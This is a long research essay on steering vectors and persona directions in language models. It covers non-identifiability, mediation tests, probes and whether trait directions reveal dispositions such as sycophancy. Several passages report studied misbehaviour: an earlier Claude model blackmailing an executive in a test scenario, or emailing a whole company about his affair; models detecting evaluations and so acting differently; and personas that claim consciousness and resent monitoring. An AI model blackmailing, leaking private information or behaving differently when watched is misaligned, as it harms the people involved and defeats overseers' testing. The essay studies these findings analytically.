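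Steering can shift the gap between two answers without changing which one the model picks. If the matching answer leads by 1.0 before steering and by 0.8 afterwards, the question counts as a failure, although the model still picks the matching answer. If the matching answer trails by 3 before steering and by 1 afterwards, the question counts as a success, although the model still picks the other answer.

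Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that a vector could work much better when the matching answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or had a particular letter. This happened even though they had balanced the letters and the yes-or-no answers in the examples. In some datasets, format explained a large part of the differences in how well the vector worked from question to question.

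Vectors that worked under the original prompts mostly still worked when the prompts included new instructions, but less well on average. They transferred better between settings where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions written for it, than on the model.

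All these figures come from a single answer token in a multiple-choice test, while most trait studies score whole replies. Some behaviours are probably still easier to steer than others when whole replies are scored. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that specific style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking were highly steerable, but whole identities were not.

### Why some behaviours steer better than others

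A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples. If two pairs differ by (4, 1) and (4, −1), the average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.97 with it. If they instead differ by (1, 4) and (1, −4), the differences are just as long but mostly cancel out, so the average is only (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.24 with it. Adding (1, 0) to an activation makes a small change that resembles neither difference.

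Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, in datasets where the individual differences pointed in more similar directions, as measured by their cosines with their average. Braun's thesis also measures how much the differences cancel out when averaged, by dividing their average length by the length of the steering vector. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset were all equally long, a ratio of 2 would mean an average cosine of 0.5, so even in the most steerable datasets a typical difference would be about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

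Steering also worked better when the matching and non-matching activations were well separated along the vector. If the two groups overlap, no single shift can move most of one group to where the other lies. In the thesis, trained classifiers could separate the groups almost completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size, so this result isn't evidence that those behaviours are easy to read.

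Researchers can calculate both measures before they steer, which makes them useful for screening. But the thesis reports only a correlation between these measures and reliable steering, and one of its results is evidence against a simple causal link. When the prompts included instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed much more, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. A shared instruction probably gives all the differences a common part that reflects the instruction instead of the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but it is a poor guide to which kind of prompt to use.

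### Adding, probing and removing

*Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta, ICML 2026) compared three ways of using a direction to control the Big Five traits in small Llama chat models. Activation addition adds the difference of means. Probe steering adds the weights of a trained probe. Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all five traits. *The Steerable Self*, which appears to be another abstract for the same comparison, reports that adding more of the vector consistently produced more of the trait. At the best layer, the judge's average scores rose by about 25%. Probe steering and ablation gave partial control at best.

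Neuroticism was hard to raise or lower by steering, so adding its direction presumably had a consistent but small effect. The trait that is hardest to change differs between studies. Handa, Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and further training in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, and had the most trouble with openness.

It makes sense that the difference of means works better for addition than a probe's direction. Adding it to typical low-trait activations gives typical high-trait ones, whereas a probe is only a rule for classifying activations. In the film-review example, a good probe pointed near (0.08, 1, 0). Adding five times that direction changes the first number by only 0.4, although favourable and unfavourable reviews differ there by 3. If the later layers rely on the first number, this vector will barely affect the output,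 however well the probe classifies reviews.

Other personality studies also found that directions were better for reading traits than for steering them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fitted directions to Big Five scores in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The directions read the traits well, but steered reliably only when the model had to choose between fixed answers, and personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) found that changing a probe's reading did not change the model's output to the same degree.

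*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports a feature that was about 13.6 times as active, on average, on inputs associated with conscientiousness as on the comparison inputs. But turning it up or down hardly changed the model's answer to a prompt about a complex situation, which included the phrase "remain calm and focused" at all five settings. The test covered only one prompt and a narrow range of strengths, so stronger steering might have had more effect.

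The failure of ablation is harder to interpret. Ablation replaces the activation h with h − (h · v)v, where v is the unit vector, so the projection onto v becomes 0. If low-trait activations project to −2 and high-trait ones to 2, ablation moves both to the middle. If they project to 3 and 7, it moves both below the normal range. Either way, it can't raise a trait in one run and lower it in the next, so it was never likely to give two-way control. It is better suited to testing whether the model needs the component along v. If a trait survives ablation, the model probably also represents it in another way, unless later layers restored the component.

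### Pushing too hard

During training, a model's later layers receive only activations that its earlier layers produce. A small addition stays close to these, but a large one can create an off-distribution activation, unlike any the model produces without steering. If ordinary replies have projections onto the direction between −2 and 6 and steering adds 20, every reply lands far outside the range the later layers were trained on. A change in behaviour at that strength may be weak evidence of what the direction does at normal values. Success at small strengths is also limited evidence. Tan and colleagues point out that success on familiar inputs only supports linearity near those inputs, a much weaker claim than that a feature has one direction everywhere.

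Stronger steering can even undo part of the effect of moderate steering. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) tried to steer several models away from interpreting what users tell them and toward simply supporting them. Moderate steering reduced the interpreting in several of the models, but some of it returned at higher strengths.

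Steering several traits in turn causes a related problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes how one intervention shifts the activations away from those the next trait's probe was trained on, until the text becomes incoherent. To prevent this, the paper proposes training each probe on activations that the earlier interventions have already shifted.

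A vector that changes a trait score may also change a good deal else, even when the model's output stays coherent. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) steered Big Five traits in 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. Changing one trait consistently changed others, even when the vectors were exactly perpendicular, and making them perpendicular could weaken the steering. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), setting a trait high instead of low changed task performance by about 12% for openness and extraversion and 4% for neuroticism.

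### What a random direction rules out

The second step of the usual argument is meant to rule out general disruption, in which any push of equal length would have the same effect. Random controls had very little effect in the OLMo study and in the work of Vetter and colleagues, so disruption alone doesn't explain their results.

Random directions are a weak comparison for a trait vector because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to it. A random sample would almost never include a direction like the early OLMo vectors, which could still steer the finished chatbot even though their cosine with the final direction was only about 0.3.

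The second step creates a problem for the third. Suppose v changes the trait, a random vector r doesn't, and their effects add up. Then v + r changes the trait as much as v does. If r is perpendicular to v and equally long, v + r points 45 degrees away from v. Every random vector that passes as a control therefore yields another vector that steers the trait, and these results give no reason to treat v, rather than v + r, as the model's representation of the trait.

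### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this worry into a theorem. A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce exactly the same observations. Their theorem concerns researchers who can read and change the activations at one layer and observe the outputs. It rests on three assumptions:

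- The later layers compute a smooth function (more precisely, one that is differentiable almost everywhere).
- The prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations.
- At least some changes to the activation affect the output.

When steering adds αv to an activation, the output scores are approximately o₀ + αJv for small strengths α. o₀ is the output without steering, and J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output score changes with each number in the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β. To this approximation, infinitely many vectors therefore steer the model equally well.

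Suppose a model's activation has three numbers, and its single output is the sum of the first two. Its readout vector is then (1, 1, 0). Adding (1, 1, 0) to the activation raises the output by 1 + 1 = 2. Adding (1, 1, 5) also raises it by 2, because the output doesn't depend on the third number. Yet the cosine between the two vectors is only 2/(√2 × √27) = 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees.

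This example follows the paper's construction, with v = (1, 1, 0), v₀ = (0, 0, 1) and β = 5. The example is exactly linear, but a language model is only approximately linear, so the theorem covers small additions. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the full non-linear case to future work.

The proof also needs more than the three stated assumptions. They guarantee that at least one direction affects the output, but the proof requires a direction that does not affect it. A model has more possible tokens than an activation has numbers, so every direction could in principle affect the output at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice not every direction does.

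The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. Suppose the readout on a second prompt is (0, 1, 1). Adding (1, 1, 0) now raises the output by 1, but adding (1, 1, 5) raises it by 6. Testing on varied prompts can therefore rule out many alternative vectors that a single prompt cannot.

They tested the idea on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered the models with each vector v, then with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and had classifiers score the outputs on 100 test prompts. The gap between the mean scores averaged 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. By convention, a gap below 0.2 is negligible.

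This supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Added vectors as long as v changed the scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as v did. They changed the text but did not change the trait scores much, which is again the second step of the usual argument.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the output less than replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v removes its effect and adds another, so it should change the output more. For formality in Llama, v changed the output by 119 and the added vector changed it by a further 64. If the effects are perpendicular, replacing one with the other should change the output by √(119² + 64²) = 135, close to the measured 137. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the added vectors were unusually harmless.

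They also compared v with a vector found by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, is hard to explain. If v clearly made the text more positive, a vector that points partly the opposite way should make it more negative, unless the rest of that vector compensates. Perhaps neither vector changed sentiment much. We can't tell from the tables, because they compare the vectors' trait scores with each other and not with an unsteered model's. In another test, the scores for v and its altered versions differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on truthfulness and agreeableness, a gap that Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

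They conclude that steering works but doesn't reveal which direction represents a trait, a limitation they call "representational, not functional". The experiments are weaker than the theorem, but the modest conclusion that behaviour alone can't single out one direction seems right.

The prompt experiments of Braun and colleagues support the same conclusion. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had similar average effects, although their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the cosines were low because the researchers recorded some activations just before the answer and others at the answer itself. Braun's thesis shows that the effects on individual questions often had little correlation between prompt types, and that for some pairs the correlation was negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects while working on different questions.

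### Narrowing down the candidates

The simplest way for defenders of the third step to rule out some rivals is to consider only directions along which the model's activations naturally vary. This excludes artificial rivals such as v + r. In the example, it excludes (1, 1, 5) if the third number is always the same in ordinary text. A difference of means always meets the restriction because it is computed from real activations. But (2, 0, 0) also raises the output by 2, and the restriction doesn't exclude it if the first number varies independently in ordinary text. Similarly, a direction for politeness could remain a rival to one for sycophancy.

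It is also hard to establish which directions a model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath found noticeable variation in only 59 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's middle layer. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the count would have been low for any model.

Another reply is to require that independent extraction methods agree. If different examples and different calculations lead to the same direction, it is unlikely to be an accident of one method. So far, trait directions often fail this test, as with the three formats for evil in OLMo. A failure isn't decisive, because a method such as principal component analysis may find the topic of the examples instead of the trait. Agreement is weak evidence if both methods use the same examples, since they can pick up the same irrelevant difference, so the test is most useful with new examples.

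Mediation tests go further because they examine how a prompt brings out the trait without steering. Researchers run the model on a prompt that elicits the trait and on a neutral one. They then set the component along the direction in the first run to its value in the second. If the trait disappears, the prompt's effect passed through that component. They can also copy the component from the first run into the second and see whether the trait appears.

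Swapping components between activations can distinguish vectors that have identical effects when added. Let the readout be (1, 1, 0) again, and suppose a prompt that elicits flattery gives the activation (2, 2, 1), while a neutral prompt gives (0, 0, 1). The outputs are 4 and 0. Replacing the first activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the neutral activation's component gives (0, 0, 1), and the output falls to 0. Doing the same along (1, 1, 5) gives about (1.85, 1.85, 0.26), and the output falls only to 3.7. The first direction therefore accounts for the whole effect of the prompt, and the second for about 7% of it.

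Mediation tests can still miss a direction that matters. If the model represents the trait in two places, removing one may change nothing, and later layers may restore what the researchers removed. The tests can also give a false positive. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the output equals the second, which is 0 on every prompt. The flattery prompt gives (2, 0) and the neutral prompt gives (0, 0). Transplanting the component along (1, 1) from the flattery run into the neutral run gives (1, 1), so the output rises by 1, although the second number carries no information about flattery. The activation (1, 1) never occurs naturally, so checking that swapped activations stay within the normal range would reveal the mistake.

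The closest thing to a mediation test for the Big Five is Sheta's ablation, which had partial effects. It sets the component to zero rather than to its value under a neutral prompt, so it may miss an effect that swapping in the neutral value would reveal. The swap would also measure the share of a prompt's effect on the trait that passes through the direction, which is more useful than a yes or no.

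## From an active direction to a behavioural disposition

A mediation test can show that a particular prompt produces flattery through a particular direction. But someone who calls a model sycophantic is also claiming something about prompts nobody has tried. They are attributing a disposition to the model, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

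### What a disposition is

A sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have long linked such claims to conditional statements, in this case that the cube would dissolve if somebody put it into water. In the simplest theory, the conditional defines the disposition, so a model would be sycophantic if it would flatter users who showed it their work.

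This definition is hard to apply, partly because everyday words for dispositions don't specify the conditions or the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "fragile" as an example. Striking a fragile thing can break it, but it is unclear whether twisting and shaking count too. "Sycophantic" is just as vague, since it could mean praising bad poems, agreeing with false claims or keeping quiet about mistakes, and a model might do one of these without the others.

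The conditional can also be false even when the disposition is present. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that is disposed to kill but might not if the victim takes an antidote. Philosophers call this masking. A system prompt that forbids compliments could mask a model's sycophancy, and the compliments might return as soon as someone removed the prompt. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses another kind of case, in which testing for the disposition would change it.

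Tests of language models have a similar problem. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model made by Anthropic. One of their scenarios gives an AI assistant the chance to blackmail an executive. The finished model was so good at noticing such tests that it never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, so they used an earlier version. Noticing the test might temporarily remove the tendency or only hide it, so a score of zero doesn't show that the disposition is absent.

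A model's replies also vary from run to run, so a disposition is better described by a rate than by a yes or no, and the rate depends on the conditions. *The Assistant Axis* reports that when its three models were asked harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of their answers were harmful. On the role-play prompts used to test activation capping, the share was 65% to 89%. The models' disposition to give harmful answers was therefore much stronger when they were playing a character.

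Researchers can easily mistake other things for a disposition. One is a momentary state. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses Aristotle's distinction between a passing emotion and a *hexis*, a stable organisation that makes some responses more likely across many situations. Flattering the boss once does not make someone a flatterer. Another is a representation of the trait. A novelist needs to understand flattery well to write about a flatterer, and Zare points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. A third is the capacity to play a role, which shows what a model can do when someone asks.

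### The summary, the villain and the unasked flatterer

Suppose a model summarises a story about a courtier who flatters a king. At a user's request, it also plays a villain who flatters his victims. Then it tells another user, who wanted an honest opinion, that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. Only the last reply is the sycophancy that developers worry about.

The same direction could well be active in all three cases. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 385 traits in Qwen2.5 7B from answers in which the model acted out either end of each trait. They then ran dialogue by 256 fictional characters through the model and projected the activations onto these directions. The resulting profiles agreed with people's ratings of the characters, so directions computed from the model's own acting also track traits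 in other speakers' words.

Sofroniew and colleagues computed a vector for each of 171 emotions from short stories about characters who felt them. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became highly active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when the model reasoned its way towards blackmailing the executive. The vector was active for both the executive's desperation and the assistant's. Emotions aren't traits, but a flattery direction could likewise be active both when the model reads flattery and when it flatters someone.

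To find out whether the model distinguishes such cases, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, with each speaker's emotion chosen at random. For each emotion, they computed four directions by measuring the human's emotion and the AI's emotion separately during the human's turns and the AI's turns. The two directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar, as were the two for the other party's emotion, but the speaker's directions were nearly perpendicular to the other party's. The results were much the same when two people with ordinary names replaced the human and the AI.

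Claude has separate directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but the researchers found none reserved for the Assistant. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present speaker's directions than to the other speaker's. The same direction can therefore be active for a character in a story and for the Assistant in its own reply, and telling the two cases apart requires checking whose words the model is processing.

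The choice of examples affects whether a direction separates the present speaker's flattery from the other speaker's. Suppose flattery by the present speaker had the direction (1, 0) and flattery by the other speaker had the direction (0, 1). If the examples came from conversations in which both sides flattered each other, the difference of means would point along (1, 1). A blunt reply to a flattering user would then project to 0.71, the same as a flattering reply to a blunt user. Researchers can avoid this by varying the two speakers' flattery independently. *Persona Vectors in Games* similarly computes separate vectors for altruism and for what a model expects of other agents.

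The Assistant Axis seems to have the same double use. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) followed Qwen3 32B through a conversation that gradually led it to claim to be conscious. In one version, they capped the model's activations only while it was writing its replies. This kept the replies near the Assistant end of the axis but barely changed the projections during the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis represents the user during those messages. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one conversation, but it is still a good reason not to treat the average projection over a whole conversation as the model's own position.

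The villain is a harder case because the model is writing the flattery itself. One test is whether the trait persists outside the role-play. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Berczi and Kim on Voldemort, the villain of *Harry Potter*. An assistant that merely plays him refuses harmful requests, but a model in which the character has been induced more deeply does not. They also cite Sturgeon and others, who found that convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. For flattery, a researcher could interrupt the scene and ask for a frank opinion of a real plan. If the model gives one, it was playing a role, though it still has a disposition to play flatterers when people ask it to.

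The unrequested flattery is the best evidence of the three, but it is only one reply. Zare suggests that a disposition resembling a value should persist when the wording changes and when nobody is there to approve. A test for this would therefore vary the user, the subject and the stakes, and include users who clearly want criticism.

### Premises between a projection and a disposition

Someone who measures a high projection and concludes that the model is sycophantic needs an argument like this:

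1. The direction tracks sycophancy that the model displays, and not only sycophancy it reads about or acts out.
2. The direction is active now.
3. It would also be active in relevant new situations.
4. Its activity in those situations would govern what the model does.
5. So the model is disposed to be sycophantic.

The second premise is easy to check, given a sensible baseline, but the conclusion doesn't strictly need it. Just as sugar is soluble while it is dry, a model can be disposed to flatter poets while it is debugging code and its flattery direction is inactive. A low projection in one conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. A high projection is a single example of the pattern in the third premise, which isn't enough to establish that pattern.

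The conclusion needs the first, third and fourth premises all to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51%.

The first premise has partial support. Researchers extract trait vectors from replies that a judge has scored for the trait, but the experiments above show that such a vector can also respond to other people's traits. Most of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from steering, which shows that a push along the direction can change behaviour. But many different vectors could have the same effect, and the direction's natural activity might affect behaviour less than a push does.

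Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to testing natural activity. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and had Claude choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Separately, they measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about each activity. Activity along the "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at 0.71, and activity along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

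They then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read about some of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even match into a win rate of about 77%. Across the 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with what the unsteered measurements suggested. This is unusually good evidence that projections predict a direction's effects, but only on stated preferences. A model might act differently from how it answers such questions.

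The blackmail scenario involves simulated actions. Across six variations of the prompt, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" vector was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to say much about how strong this relationship is, but steering supports it. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

The rate of a single behaviour can be misleading. When they subtracted the "calm" vector at the highest strength, the model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair instead of blackmailing him, so counting only blackmail would have made its behaviour look better.

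### Predicting the next answer

*The Assistant Axis* contains the most direct test of the third and fourth premises for a direction that describes character. The researchers combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, giving 2,750 opening exchanges per model, and projected the first answer in each exchange onto the axis. They then continued each conversation separately with each of 440 harmful questions and recorded the share of second answers that were harmful.

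The second answer was harmful more often when the first lay further from the Assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so the projection accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers. Any single answer is harder to predict than these figures suggest, because averaging over 440 questions removes much of the noise.

The model's behaviour also depends heavily on which character it has moved towards, so the remaining variance isn't just noise. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. A projection near that end is therefore fairly reassuring, while one far from it shows mainly that the model has left its usual character. Predicting what it will do next would require other directions, or just the name of the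 role.

The correlation may not be evidence about the direction, because the role prompt comes before both answers and could affect each separately. Someone who had read only the prompts might predict the harmful answers as well as the projection does. Comparing the ten openings within each role would help. If the openings with the lowest projections led to the most harm, the projection would give information about harm that the prompt doesn't.

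There is some evidence that a model's earlier position on the axis affects its later replies. Transformers store vectors computed from earlier tokens, and attention blocks use them when processing later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took the conversation in which Qwen had come to claim consciousness and shifted the stored vectors for its past replies by about 15% along the axis, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. On twelve further questions, with ten answers each, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the new character).

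This result is also preliminary, but it suggests how a trait could persist from one reply to the next while the projection during the user's messages serves a different function. Such a disposition would last as long as the conversation. A new conversation starts without the stored vectors, so showing that the trait would reappear there requires other evidence.

### Probes outside their training data

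A direction that works only on the examples used to find it can't support the third premise. Truth is a good test case because we can usually check independently whether a statement is true. Zare summarises four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for saying a model represents something like a belief. The probe should be accurate, its readings should stay consistent when the wording changes, the same probe should work across subjects, and the model should use the information the probe reads.

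Herrmann and Levinstein criticise existing probes because training for accuracy alone can't separate truth from other properties that coincide with it in a dataset. For example, suppose that 95% of the true statements in a dataset are widely believed and 95% of the false ones are not. A probe that had learned to detect popular belief would be 95% accurate on that dataset, but it would get nearly everything wrong on a list of popular myths and little-known facts.

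Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 result by Lampinen and others, who found that a truth direction, which separates claims a model represents as true from those it represents as false, also depends on the current persona. If the model has taken on the character of a conspiracy theorist, the direction might mark the conspiracy theory as true. This would be a serious problem for a lie detector, since a false statement might look sincere. Sturgeon found that ordinary historical roles leave truth representations largely intact, which suggests that the problem depends on how deeply the model has taken on the character.

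A deception probe has to read something the text doesn't show. Sofroniew and colleagues tried something close to this when they looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion, including an emotion the character was hiding. They trained one probe on dialogues of five kinds to choose between 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new examples of the same kinds, the results were:

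| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe was highly accurate on held-out examples, even though the emotion may never appear in the text. But on ordinary documents its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. If the model does record such an emotion, they think it may do so in a non-linear form, or in the vectors that attention retrieves when the model needs them. High accuracy on held-out examples can therefore be weak evidence that a probe will work on other data.

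All this assumes that nobody is trying to fool the probe, but someone who controls a model's training or inputs can also make its activations mislead a monitor.

### Traits and situations

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far a person's traits explain their behaviour. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) write that early trait theorists such as Gordon Allport assumed that people behave consistently across situations. From 1968 onwards, Walter Mischel showed that stable traits alone explain behaviour poorly. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's consistency often lies in a stable pattern linking situations to behaviour.

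Suppose Ann flatters her superiors in 80% of conversations and her friends in 20%, while Ben does the reverse. If each talks equally often to both groups, they both flatter people half the time, so a single flattery score would not distinguish them. But each has a stable pattern, and anyone who knows it can predict their behaviour well. In the Assistant Axis results, the user's latest message accounted for over half of the variance in the model's position, which is likewise compatible with a lasting disposition, provided the model responds to similar messages in similar ways.

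Wei and colleagues looked for such patterns in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They sorted questions into 30 topics and had the models answer them under prompts for opposite ends of each Big Five factor. A neuron counted as a persona neuron for a topic if the two prompts changed how often it was active by more than 10 percentage points. They then reduced the activity of these neurons to a few dimensions. Similar topics tended to lie close together, but the most distant topics within one factor were about as far apart as different factors were.

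They conclude that the models' personalities depend on the situation. The topics could explain part of this. The comparison used how often each selected neuron was active, which may also depend on whether the answer is about cooking or law. Two equally extraverted answers could then lie far apart.

Their steering results are easier to interpret. Their method chooses which neurons to change based on the question's topic. On PersonalityBench, it scored 9.59 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that also steers neurons, and the variance of its scores was lower (0.30 compared with 0.49). On a new benchmark covering all 30 topics, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. Taking the situation into account helps, but most of the steering effect doesn't require it.

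Questionnaires raise a related doubt because they have a model describe its behaviour in general. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5 7B scored clearly lower on conscientiousness in two questionnaires than in a judge's ratings of its answers to open questions. The open answers are closer to behaviour, though they too are mostly descriptions of what the model would do. Time also matters, since a study by Kovač and others (2024), cited by Zare, found that the ordering of the values models expressed across simulated contexts became less stable as conversations grew longer.

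Zare concludes from this, and from the success of persona vectors, that a persona is a parameter people can control rather than a commitment that maintains itself. That seems a fair description of current models, but it doesn't imply that they have no dispositions. An untempered sheet of glass is fragile even though a factory could temper it to make it less so.

### Do human trait words fit?

All of these studies describe models with words that people invented to describe each other. Geng and colleagues tested whether such words relate to one another in a model as they do in people's ratings. The human data came from an online quiz where volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each pair of scales, they calculated the correlation between the ratings across 2,000 characters, and the correlation between the two scales' directions in Qwen2.5 7B. With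 385 scales, this gave 73,920 pairs to compare.

The two sets of correlations agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.77. The model's two main axes also resembled social warmth and intellectual competence, the axes that psychologists find in people's impressions of each other.

Part of the agreement may come from the method. The prompts named characters who had extreme ratings in the same quiz, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". If one character served as an example for two traits, the directions for those traits would probably be more alike. On the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, leaving out the names reduced the agreement from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far more than chance would produce.

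The result shows that the model has learned which traits people think go together, but it gives little evidence about which traits go together in the model's own behaviour. Zare similarly argues that because human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, a model that learns to predict this writing can acquire those relations without having emotions of its own.

Another approach starts from a model's behaviour and looks for traits in it. Researchers generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users of 25 types. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found four factors. They named them tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about claiming too much).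 The factors partly reappeared in other models.

None of these is a Big Five factor, which suggests that the standard list may miss some of the main ways assistants vary. But the Big Five describe differences between people, whereas these factors come from differences in one model's answers after different conversations, so they may be closer to moods or reactions to a situation than to lasting traits. The data were also the model's self-reports. Training the model for more initiative and training it for less both reduced its epistemic caution, so the factors were hard to change separately.

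Human words may therefore work well for describing a model's replies, which people read and react to, but poorly for predicting which of its behaviours will change together.

### A mind or a character

If a persona direction does correspond to a disposition, something must have that disposition. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity that could be if language models have anything like minds, and they consider three answers to be serious candidates:

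- The virtual instance view: each conversation with a model has its own mind, whichever computers run it.
- The instance-persona view: a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation can contain several minds in succession.
- The model-persona view: a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, so the same mind appears in every conversation where that persona does.

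Those who favour the persona views start from the fact that beliefs and desires help explain behaviour only if they fit together. A conversation may begin with a helpful assistant and end with a character that claims to be conscious and resents being monitored. No single set of desires predicts both halves well, but a separate set for each persona might. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Gilg and others of a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. The direction is weakly active for writing a phishing email under the ordinary Assistant, but strongly active under an evil persona. On this view, preferences belong to the persona. This would also matter for AI welfare, because a being that can be harmed presumably needs reasonably coherent preferences.

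Their opponents reply that a persona is a personality, not a person, since many people can share a personality and one person can change theirs. Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his head. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually describe him as one man whose character changed. A language model also still has access to its vectors from earlier in the conversation after its persona changes. If the change created a new mind, that mind would start with another's memories. Beckmann and Butlin accept this as a real drawback of the instance-persona view. They consider the personality objection coherent but think nobody is forced to accept it.

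Others doubt that there is a lasting mind to locate. Beckmann and Butlin report Jonathan Birch's view that too little connects one step of the computation to the next, and that the apparent partner in the conversation is an illusion. They reply that the stored vectors carry much more than the transcript does. Zare sets a higher standard for character. The system must have something at stake, a history that shapes it, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Current language models don't meet this standard, so for Zare a persona direction shows some functional organisation without a character in the full sense.

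The persona views also depend on the empirical claim that the space of personas has distinct regions where models tend to settle. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three: the Assistant, the evil persona of emergent misalignment, and the character that claims to be conscious. If personas shaded into each other, any boundary between two minds would be arbitrary. Researchers could test this by steering a model from one region to another in small steps. A sudden change in many unrelated behaviours at the same step would support a boundary, while a gradual change in each would count against one.

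The choice between these views affects what counts as evidence for a disposition. If sycophancy belongs to the Assistant persona wherever it appears, a flattering reply in one conversation is evidence about the same individual in the next. If each conversation has its own mind, the two conversations involve different individuals, and inferring from one to the other relies on their having the same weights and similar prompts.
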